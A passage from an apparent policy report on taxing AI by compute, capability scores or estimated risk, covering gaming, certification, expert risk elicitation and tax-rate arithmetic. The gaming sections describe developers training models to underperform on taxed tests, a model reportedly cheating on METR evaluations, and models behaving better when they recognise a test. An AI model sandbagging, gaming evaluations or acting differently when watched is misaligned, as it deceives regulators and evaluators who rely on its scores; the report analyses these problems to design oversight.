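Legal thresholds on training compute create a similar step, because a developer just below 10^25 FLOP usually avoids the extra duties that European law attaches to models with systemic risk. Bunching just below that threshold would be hard to detect, because Epoch AI's estimates of undisclosed compute are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Sallee and Slemrod could detect bunching among cars because officials calculate fuel economy to a fraction of a mile per gallon.

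### How each AI measure could be gamed

Compute is the hardest of the three measures to fake, because chips, electricity bills and rental contracts all leave records. Developers would mostly game what counts as part of the training run. A developer might have a separate company train a model and then buy it as the starting point for its own, or classify some training as an experiment. It could also use the legal margin for error in estimates. The European Commission's guidelines accept errors of up to 30%, so a run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be estimated at just under the European threshold. Officials with access to the records could find most of these tricks and prevent them with better definitions. They would have more trouble with developers shifting compute from training to inference, which is lawful and often sensible.

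Capability scores are much easier to lower, because the developer controls the model. It could train the model to do badly on known questions, supply poor tools for the test, or allow too little compute for each answer. An outside tester might mistake the result for the model's real limit.

Developers usually profit from high scores, which they use to attract customers and investors, so a low score on a general test is fairly believable. METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated to succeed. A tax on capability would give developers a reason to score low. They already have some reason to score low on tests of dangerous abilities, because their own rules require them to add safeguards when they put a model in a higher risk category.

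The market would discourage some of this gaming. Car buyers and tax rules both rewarded a low fuel-consumption figure, but AI customers want high scores. A developer that lowered its result on a general programming test to save tax would lose sales, unless it could show customers one score and officials another. However, customers do not choose a chatbot for its knowledge of pathogens, and they would not notice if the developer hid it. The market therefore gives the least protection against gaming on the tests closest to catastrophic harm.

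Developers would game estimated risk through the evidence they give assessors. A developer knows more about its model than any assessor does, and could report only favourable tests or hire the assessor most likely to agree with it. Banks have faced a similar temptation when regulators let them use their own risk models. But a tax on estimated risk has the advantage of giving developers a reason to build real safeguards, which can also lower the tax. Whether they build these safeguards or only describe them well depends on how closely assessors check.

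### Models that recognise a test

A test result can also mislead without any plan by the developer, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI training run. One run cannot show how common the problem is, but the rise is worrying because it suggests that ordinary progress in training may make tests less reliable.

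A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in testing than it is in use. This makes low scores for dangerous behaviour hard to trust, including OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. High scores are still informative because they show that the model can behave dangerously.

The effect resembles that of Volkswagen's emissions software, but the company's engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. Under a capability or risk tax, a developer might notice that its models scored lower on the taxed measure after some change in training and keep the change. It would pay less tax, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that it had cheated.

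### Outside testers and fines

The most obvious remedy is for the government to choose and pay the testers, perhaps from the tax. The testers could use questions that the developer has never seen and try to draw out abilities that the model does not show at first. Outsiders uncovered the Volkswagen fraud by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to check records of what released models do for users. A model cannot detect this kind of test, because the work is real. But the records contain users' private conversations, and catastrophic misuse should be so rare that a sample would probably contain none.

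A government could also base the tax on the scores that developers advertise, which would discourage them from showing officials a weaker model. Developers might then stop publishing scores, and the public would know less about AI.

Fines have to be larger when detection is less likely. In the example above, the developer gains $18 million by training its model to fail the test. If auditors catch this one time in ten, the back tax and fine together must exceed $180 million for gaming to lose money on average. The European limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would allow a fine that large only for a company with turnover of $6 billion or more. A start-up with a dangerous model and $100 million in turnover would risk a $3 million fine at that percentage. Very large fines also require good proof, which officials would rarely have if their only evidence was a suspiciously low score.

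### Smoother and weaker incentives

A smooth schedule removes the reason to bunch at the thresholds. If the Gas Guzzler Tax rose by $100 for each tenth of a mile per gallon lost, a carmaker would save $100 instead of $1,000 by moving from 22.4 to 22.5. But a smooth schedule still rewards gaming everywhere along the scale. The EU's carbon limits had no such steps, yet the whole industry gamed the test. A smooth schedule also requires officials to measure every AI model precisely, and capability tests are better at showing which side of a line a model falls on.

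Following Holmstrom and Milgrom, a government might set the tax rate lower than the harm alone would justify, so that developers had less to gain from distorting the measure. But a lower rate could discourage honest improvements before it discourages gaming. If the tax in the example fell from $5 million a point to $2.5 million, the developer would no longer remove dangerous material from the training data, because doing so would save $10 million and cost $15 million. Training the model to fail the test would still bring a net gain of $8 million. The tax would have to fall below $500,000 a point before gaming cost more than it saved, and at that rate the tax would have almost no effect on anything else. A lower rate works better where gaming is expensive, as it probably is with compute.

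Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict a competing activity instead of paying more for the one it wants. For AI, this suggests banning particular tricks, such as training on official test questions, and requiring basic safeguards instead of relying on a tax to encourage them.

### Making developers prove that they are safe

All these remedies rely on officials to detect evasion by developers. Hemous, Cicala and Olsen (2022), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, propose a tax that gives firms a reason to reveal their true emissions. Each firm can pay tax on its verified emissions or pay a default charge based on the average emissions of uncertified firms. The cleanest firms certify first, which raises the default charge for the rest, so the next cleanest want to certify too.

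Suppose officials know that five AI models together cause $200 million of expected harm a year, but not that the individual figures are $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $100 million. Certification costs $3 million, and the default charge starts at the average, $40 million. The three safest developers certify, because each then pays at most $33 million, including certification. The other two models cause $140 million of expected harm between them, so the default rises to $70 million. The fourth developer then certifies and pays $43 million in all. The default for the last developer becomes $100 million, which equals its model's expected harm, and officials never had to inspect that model.

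Hemous and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the benefit to society when the tax is small:

W = s × W(ideal) + (1 − s) × W(flat) − certification costs

Here W(ideal) is welfare if officials could tax each firm's true emissions at no cost, and W(flat) is welfare if every firm is taxed on the average emission rate. The share s is the variance of the emission rates that firms are taxed on, divided by the variance of their true rates. For the five developers, s is 0.64 after the first three certify and 1 after the fourth. R-squared is used the same way to grade a proxy tax, but s rises as more developers certify.

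The scheme also rewards filters and safeguards, which a tax on compute does not, because a certified firm that reduces its emissions pays less. For methane from the oil and gas fields of Texas and New Mexico, Hemous and colleagues estimate that a levy on production would cut emissions by about 4%, while a tax on emissions would cut them by 80%. They expect nearly all producers to certify eventually. These results come from a model, not from a scheme in operation.

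However, firms tend to certify too much. When the fourth developer certifies, its tax falls by $30 million and the last developer's rises by the same amount, so most of its private gain comes at the last developer's expense. Hemous and colleagues therefore recommend a fee for certifying.

Certification also works less well when some customers are outside the tax. In an application to Brazilian steel sold to richer countries, a well-designed scheme achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from a global carbon tax. Unrestricted certification did slightly worse than an ordinary carbon tariff, because dirtier producers expanded to supply the untaxed markets. An AI developer might likewise certify a carefully guarded model for sale at home and sell a riskier one abroad, where it could still contribute to a disaster that crossed borders.

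A more basic difficulty is that officials must know the total harm to calculate the default charge. Scientists can estimate the methane escaping from a whole oil field by measuring the air, but no such measurement exists for AI risk. A government could instead use its judgement to set a deliberately high default. If it chose $15 million in the example, only the safest developer would certify, and the most dangerous would pay 15% of what it should. If it chose $500 million, every developer would certify, and officials would have to verify them all.

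Certification also depends on trustworthy inspection, which can fail even for a physical harm such as methane leaks. According to Earthworks' *Certified Gaslighting*, private companies certify almost 40% of American gas, which lets producers claim lower emissions. Common Dreams reports that the certifiers' monitors picked up only one of the 23 pollution events that Earthworks detected. Earthworks campaigns against the industry, so its count needs independent checking, but it could at least compare the monitors' readings with gas escaping from a well. By contrast, an inspector who certifies an AI model as low-risk has to judge how likely the model is to cause an event that has never happened.

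## Estimated risk as the measure

Estimated risk is an assessor's judgement of how likely an AI model is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, given its safeguards, who can use it and what they use it for. It is a direct estimate of expected harm (probability times severity), whereas training compute and test scores are only proxies for it.

### Why this base rewards safeguards

Suppose two developers use the same compute to train equally capable models. Without safeguards, each model would cause an expected $100 million of harm a year. The first developer spends $30 million on screening users and blocking dangerous requests, and assessors judge that this removes 90% of the risk. The second adds no safeguards. Under a tax on estimated risk, the first would owe $10 million and the second $100 million. Under a tax on compute or capability, both would owe the same amount, so the first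 would be $30 million worse off than the second.

Only a tax on estimated risk rewards a developer for making a model safer without making it weaker. Even a compute tax with a discount for inspected safeguards, like the one modelled on Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge, would need a risk estimate to set the discount.

The estimate applies to a model in a particular setting, so it changes if the developer publishes the weights or lets the model control more equipment. It also depends on things outside the developer's control, so a developer's tax could rise because a terrorist group had recruited a biologist. The increase would be correct in theory, since the model would have become more dangerous, but it makes the tax hard to predict.

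Assessors must also decide what to compare the model with. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024) prefer to count only the increase a model causes. But if two developers publish equally dangerous models, each can say that its model adds nothing because the other is available, and neither would owe any tax. Koessler and colleagues warn that including rivals' expected models in the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

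### Different jobs for the three thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Under American aviation rules, for instance, failures that prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think AI regulation needs thresholds for compute, capability and risk, because each serves a different purpose.

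Compute is the first filter, as Heim and Koessler also recommend. Capability is the main trigger for extra safety measures, including a pause in development. Risk would be the ideal basis for deciding when those measures are needed, because it refers to the harm itself, but risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle such decisions.

They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mostly to set capability thresholds. A company might decide that it will not raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than one in 100,000. Its experts might judge that a model able to guide a beginner through making a virus would raise the chance by more than that. The company would then test for that ability and strengthen its safeguards before any model gained it. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures to require.

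A tax on estimated risk shares some of the advantages of risk thresholds. Risk estimates can measure cyberattacks and engineered diseases in the same units, so developers have reason to spend their safety budgets where they prevent the most harm. Regulators also don't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which leaves developers free to invent cheaper ones.

Koessler and colleagues' caution matters even more for a tax. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still help a company choose which abilities to test for, but if officials multiply it by a tax rate, the bill is wrong by the same factor.

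### Building an estimate for cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In one, criminals break into a small company through its internet-facing software, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom.

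They begin by estimating the yearly losses from each kind of attack without AI. The estimate has four parts: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so they multiply the probabilities of the steps. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it.

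They then ask experts how each number would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve a given problem from a cybersecurity benchmark. The figures below are invented, but the calculation is the same.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of getting in | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 60% | 70% |
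| Chance of stealing the data | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $30 million | $113 million |

AI adds about $83 million to the expected loss in this example. None of the seven inputs rises by more than 25%, but together the increases nearly quadruple the loss. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts had set each number 20% too high, the estimated loss would be about 3.6 times too high.

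Experts supply these numbers because there is little evidence. Criminals do not publish their failures, and companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Regulators in other industries also rely on expert judgement when they lack data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

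Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each number, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. To combine the answers, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every number from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values.

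The human experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The AI models of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. They lowered it for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way.

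Human experts and the AI model disagreed widely on the one scenario that both assessed. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these figures together could make the experts' estimate of the increase in risk more than ten times the model's. A tax authority that used an AI model for its estimates would also be relying on a product made by one of the taxpayers.

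The human estimates were lopsided too. A few very high values had pulled their average above the middle half of the simulated results. If eight experts put the yearly harm from a model at $50 million and a ninth puts it at $5 billion, the average is $600 million, compared with $50 million without the ninth expert. A corrective tax should be based on the average, because rare disasters count towards expected harm, so one person's opinion could determine more than 90% of the bill.

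The SaferAI estimates have a more serious problem as a tax base, because they don't account for safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can fully use an AI model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a model with open weights. That assumption is reasonable for studying what AI could do for criminals, but a tax based on the estimates would be as high for a carefully guarded model as for an unguarded one with the same test scores. This removes the main reason for taxing risk instead of capability. Assessors could include the chance that a safeguard stops each step, but they would need evidence of how often safeguards hold against determined attackers.

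Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, and the numbers are already useful for that.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

There is far less data on epidemics started with help from AI than on cybercrime, which leaves a record of losses. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then asked how the estimate would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

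The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

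On these figures, the precautions remove about 90% of the increase without making AI less capable. This is good evidence that experts think a tax on capability alone would miss something important. The figures do not show how much of the credit should go to AI developers, because a different industry is responsible for screening orders for genetic material.

The same forecasters were poor at predicting how soon AI would reach these abilities. Most thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025.

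In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates how AI is used in biology, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete all three main tasks, but only 5% did, compared with 7% of the group without it. The virologists' median forecast was 40%, further from the result than the median for the biosecurity experts or the tournament forecasters. These groups of forecasters were small, so the difference between them may be chance, but it is awkward for a tax authority, which would naturally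 consult virologists first.

The 77 forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. A tax based on a risk of 1% would be 200 times a tax based on 0.005%. After the forecasters saw the results of the laboratory trial and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved closer together and the median fell to 0.2%.

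The two studies are hard to reconcile. The first group forecast a risk of 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. The second group forecast 0.3%, even though AI had already done so by then. The groups and the questions differed somewhat, so both forecasts could be right. But only a tax based on the first study would have risen fivefold when o3 passed the test.

The severity of a harm is as uncertain as its probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI abilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people instead, the same rise in probability would add only 850 expected deaths a year. These figures are for AI in general, but a tax would need an estimate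 of how much each company's model adds to the risk.

### Ratings in words

Developers usually describe risk in words instead of numbers. Anthropic, for example, has published ratings of "very low" and later "low". Readers can infer from the change that the company thought the risk had grown, but not by how much. If "very low" means one in a million and "low" means one in 10,000, the expected harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe rose from $1 million to $100 million. If the words mean one in 10,000 and one in 5,000, it only doubled.

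A rating in words is also hard to prove wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that if assessors predict a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the prediction has clearly failed, but if they predict that damage will rise "significantly", they can always argue about what they meant.

Regulators can define risk ratings with numbers. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Ratings defined this way could support a licence or a requirement for more safeguards, but they would make a poor tax base. If each rating covered a tenfold range of risk and the tax rose tenfold from one rating to the next, a developer near a boundary could save 90% of its tax by persuading an assessor to choose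 the lower rating.

Koessler and colleagues expect companies to exploit the uncertainty in risk estimates to get the answers they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, and that companies ask different assessors to judge different steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient figure.

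### Banks that measure their own risk

Banking regulators have already let companies estimate the risks that determine their own regulatory requirements. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Riskier loans require more capital. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany applied from 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

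Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared German banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under model-based regulation defaulted more often than other loans, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models implied.

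In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, agreed to limit how much banks could gain from using their own risk models. A bank's calculated total risk may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard method. The committee also set minimum values for some of the banks' estimates and stopped banks from using their own models for certain assets.

An AI regulator could copy the floor, using compute or test scores as the standard method. If the standard method put a developer's tax at $100 million and the developer's own risk estimate put it at $10 million, a 72.5% floor would make the developer owe $72.5 million. The floor limits the reward for real safeguards as much as the gain from a dishonest estimate. The developer in the earlier example, which spent $30 million on safeguards, would save only $27.5 million in tax, so the safeguards would no longer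 be worth buying.

Researchers could show that the German banks had underestimated their risk because enough loans defaulted to compare with the forecasts. An AI regulator would have no such record of catastrophes, so a developer could underestimate the risk for years without anyone being able to show it.

### Developers who believe their products are safe

A tax can also fail when a developer sincerely thinks its product is safer than the rest of society does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles prove this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using an economic model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer releases an AI product to everyone or to a limited number of trial users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is. In the second period, it decides whether to sell the product to everyone or withdraw it. Without regulation, the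 developer releases the product too widely because most of the harm falls on others.

A tax charged after harm occurs works only if the developer and society agree about the danger. Suppose the developer earns $6 per user, and society expects each user to cause $10 of harm to others, but the developer expects only $2. If the developer shared society's view, it would expect to pay $10 per user in tax and would not release the product. Because it expects to pay only $2, it releases the product, and society expects a net loss of $4 per user.

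The government could instead charge $10 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer would lose $4 on each user and would not release the product to everyone straight away. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax in advance can also produce the right decision in the second period, when the regulator sets it at zero for a product that benefits society and at 100% of revenue for one that does not.

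The trial is where the tax goes wrong. A developer may accept losses during a trial if it expects the results to clear the way for a profitable release. Say that a full release would be worth $100 million if the trial showed the product to be safe enough, and that the chance of the trial settling the matter is the square root of its size as a share of 10 million users. The expected gain from a trial of n users is then

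p × $100 million × √(n / 10 million) − $4 × n

where p is the probability that the product is safe enough. If society puts p at 20%, the best trial has 625,000 users. If the developer puts it at 80%, it wants a trial of 10 million, and society expects to lose $20 million on a trial of that size.

A tax of $22 per user would reduce this developer's trial to 625,000 users. But under the same tax, a developer that shared society's view would run a trial of only about 39,000 users, which would probably reveal nothing. The right tax rate therefore depends on what the developer believes, which the regulator cannot observe. Asking developers would not help, because optimists would face the higher rate and so would pretend to be worried. A single rate can only be a compromise between different kinds of developer.

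Approval avoids the problem. The regulator limits the trial to 625,000 users and charges no tax. Both developers earn $6 per trial user, so both use the whole allowance. The regulator then looks at the results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. It needs its own estimate of the harm but does not need to know what the developer thinks. In the model, this achieves the best outcome for society.

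The result also holds if developers cannot pay for all the damage they might do. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by limiting the tax in each period to that period's revenue. Approval still works under this limit, but a tax after the harm fails even if everyone agrees about the danger, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it could pay.

### What the case for approval assumes

The proof defines the best outcome by society's beliefs. It also assumes that the developer and society hold fixed views and that neither learns from the other's disagreement. If the developer were optimistic because it knew more about its product, a regulator following this policy might keep a useful product off the market. The policy is more attractive for AI if developers' optimism comes mainly from hope or self-interest.

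The model has only one developer, so it leaves out competition. A real developer might lose its customers to a rival during the trial, or move to a country that does not require one. Competition might also make the optimism worse, since the companies most confident in their products would be the most likely to press ahead.

The taxes in the main result are proportional to the number of users. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a different tax would match approval, such as one that took all of a developer's revenue if it departed from the right trial size. Such a tax is in effect a cap enforced by a very large fine. Their result is therefore a strong argument against an ordinary tax per user, but not against every financial penalty used to enforce a limit.

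Approval also depends on being able to reverse a release. In the model, a product the developer withdraws does no harm in the second period. That is realistic for a chatbot on the developer's own servers but not for published weights. A regulator would have to treat publishing weights as a full release, even if the developer called it a trial.

Finally, the trial has to reveal something about the harm. A trial may well show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice or helps users commit fraud. But if a product has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, 9,999 out of 10,000 year-long trials would end without one. The regulator would then have to decide whether to approve the product using almost the same risk estimate as before.

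## Whether a tax rate on AI risk can be estimated

To turn a probability of disaster into a tax rate, officials also have to put a dollar value on the disaster and decide how much of the probability comes from the taxed activity. The arithmetic is simple, but small changes in the inputs produce very different rates.

### The arithmetic

The tax on one unit of the base is

t = Δp × L ÷ (1 + r)^T

where Δp is the extra probability of disaster that the unit causes and L is the loss if the disaster happens. The discount rate r makes a cost count for less the later it comes, and T is the number of years until the disaster would happen.

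Suppose a training run adds one in a million to the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Such figures are based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death. At that value, 10 million deaths cost $100 trillion, and the tax on the run would be one millionth of that, or $100 million. If the disaster would come ten years after the run, a 2% annual discount rate lowers the tax to $82 million, and a 7% rate lowers it to $51 million.

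To turn this into a rate per operation, officials need to know the size of the run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $490 million, or 98 cents per 10^18 FLOP. The table applies different added probabilities to a run of that size, without discounting.

| Added chance of the disaster | Charge for the run | Charge per 10^18 FLOP | Charge compared with training cost |
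|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $1 million | 0.2 cents | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | 2 cents | 2% |
| 1 in a million | $100 million | 20 cents | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $2 | 2 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $20 | 20 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $200 | 200 times |

The rate of 70 cents per 10^18 FLOP in earlier examples, which comes to $350 million for this run, would be right if the run added 3.5 in a million to the chance of disaster. If it added 35 in a million, the right bill would be $3.5 billion. Nobody can tell these two risks apart by watching AI development.

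The charge is much smaller as a share of all the compute used to develop a model, including experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies. At OpenAI's share, a charge equal to 20% of the final run's cost would add about 2% to the compute cost of developing the model.

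A tax per FLOP would also be a different share of costs for different developers, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. By Denain and Wu's formula, a developer that pays $2 an hour for an H800 chip and uses a quarter of its rated speed spends about $2.25 on 10^18 FLOP, more than twice the figure for Grok 4. The same tax would be a smaller share of that developer's costs.

### No disasters to count

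Car insurers estimate the chance of a crash by counting crashes. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so the record supports only a weak upper limit on their probability. After n trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that the chance per trial is below about 3 ÷ n. Fifty large training runs without a disaster therefore show that the chance is probably below 6% per run. At 6%, the charge would be $6 trillion. Bringing the limit down to one in a million would take about three million runs. These limits also assume that the runs resemble each other, although each generation of models is more capable than the last.

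Officials would have to rely on experts, but in one study of catastrophic outbreaks, even the middle half of forecasters gave estimates that spanned a factor of 200. Surveys of AI researchers produce much higher risk estimates for AI as a whole. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists reasons to distrust researchers' survey answers about AI risk. He points out that people tend to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle, and that the wording of a question affects the answer. He also quotes critics who think the survey's sponsors wanted alarming results. If researchers who believed 0.1% answered 5%, a tax based on their answers would be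 50 times too high.

He also asks whether averaging the estimates is right. When people have several plausible probabilities and no good way to weight them, some prefer the choice that works out best if the worst one is true, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Using the table's figures, an official who reasoned this way would charge $100 billion a run.

### Dividing a risk that developers share

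Officials would still have to divide an estimate for AI as a whole among training runs. Suppose AI brings a 1% chance of the 10-million-death disaster over the next decade, and developers carry out 1,000 large runs in that time. If the risk is divided equally, each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the disaster and is charged $1 billion. If ten of the runs account for nine tenths of the risk, the charge should be $90 billion for each of those ten and about $100 million for each of the others, but officials would need to identify the ten in advance.

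The harm from one run also depends on how quickly safety research advances, so it is uncertain whether the tax should be positive at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while their safety research builds up knowledge that makes each later stage less dangerous. If the companies slow down, they know more when they reach each stage, but they also spend more months running systems that could cause a catastrophe.

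In Gan's main scenario the extra knowledge matters more, so slowing down saves lives. If safety knowledge does not grow, slowing down from any speed raises the risk. Gan assumes these inputs rather than estimating them, but the possibility is serious. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes research in which faster development never raises existential risk and may lower it, because it can bring safety sooner. On that view, the corrective tax on training compute would be zero or negative, meaning a subsidy.

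### What extinction would cost

The central example assumed 10 million deaths. If the disaster killed all 8 billion people, the loss at $10 million per death would be $80 quadrillion, and the tax on a run that raised its chance by one in a million would be $80 billion. A government that counted only its own citizens would calculate a lower tax, about $3.4 billion for the United States.

The $10 million value comes from small risks to individuals, so applying it to the death of everyone at once extrapolates far beyond them. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. If extinction also prevents future lives, the loss grows with the number of future people that officials count. Jones's modest version adds one generation of the present size, which triples the loss. Counting a trillion future people at $10 million each would put the charge for the run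 with a one-in-a-million risk at $10 trillion.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. A tax authority would probably also count only deaths among people alive today. That removes the most extreme tax rates, but the loss could still be anywhere from 10 million to 8 billion deaths.

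Some economic models imply a ban instead of a tax. In the baseline case of *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), society should develop AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%, far less than the median in the researchers' survey. In an earlier paper, Jones found that society should accept fairly large risks if AI also lowers ordinary death rates. Both answers depend on how much people value extra wealth and longer lives, which researchers cannot determine by studying AI systems.

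### Why today's damage gives the wrong rate

Knowing exactly how much harm today's training runs do would not be enough to set the right tax, because that tax equals the marginal damage at the best level of activity. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, give the example of a factory that does 50 cents of damage with each extra unit of output. Once the owner has made the worthwhile changes, such as installing smoke controls, each extra unit does only 20 cents of damage. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a 50-cent tax would make the factory cut back too far.

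The problem did not arise at the dye works, where every tonne did $30 of damage, but it could be large for AI. In Gan's scenario, an extra month of delay removes 33 times as much risk at racing speed as at the pace the three companies would choose together.

Baumol and Oates warn that a government may never settle on the right tax rate if it starts with today's damage and recalculates as developers respond. Suppose the first run of the year is worth $11 million to its developer, the second $10 million, and so on down to nothing for the twelfth. The first run does $2 million of damage, and each later run does $2 million more than the one before. Without a tax, developers carry out twelve runs, and the last does $24 million of damage. A $24 million tax stops all of them. The next run would then do only $2 million of damage, so officials cut the tax to $2 million, and developers carry out ten.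 The tenth does $20 million of damage, so officials raise the tax to $20 million, which stops all runs again. The right rate is $8 million, which would lead to four runs, but officials keep switching between $2 million and $20 million.

A tax on estimated risk mostly avoids this difficulty. The tax rate equals the loss, which comes to $100 million for each one-in-a-million chance in the central example, and the bill falls automatically as developers add safeguards. But officials need a separate risk estimate for every model.

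Baumol and Oates concluded that the trouble with corrective taxes is that "we do not know how to determine the dosages". They proposed choosing a pollution target instead and adjusting the tax until polluters met it.

### What carbon has that AI lacks

Governments have calculated a rate for one global harm, climate change. The rate is called the social cost of carbon, and it is the estimated damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists project population, output and emissions far into the future, then run a climate model with and without the extra tonne. They convert the difference in temperature into deaths, lost crops, flooding and energy costs, and discount each year's damage to its present value.

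American officials have used very different values for the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration began with about $21 in 2010, and later revisions brought the figure to about $51 in 2020 dollars. The first Trump administration cut it to between $1 and $7, mainly by counting only damage inside the United States and discounting future damage more heavily. The Biden administration went back to $51 in 2021, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted $190.

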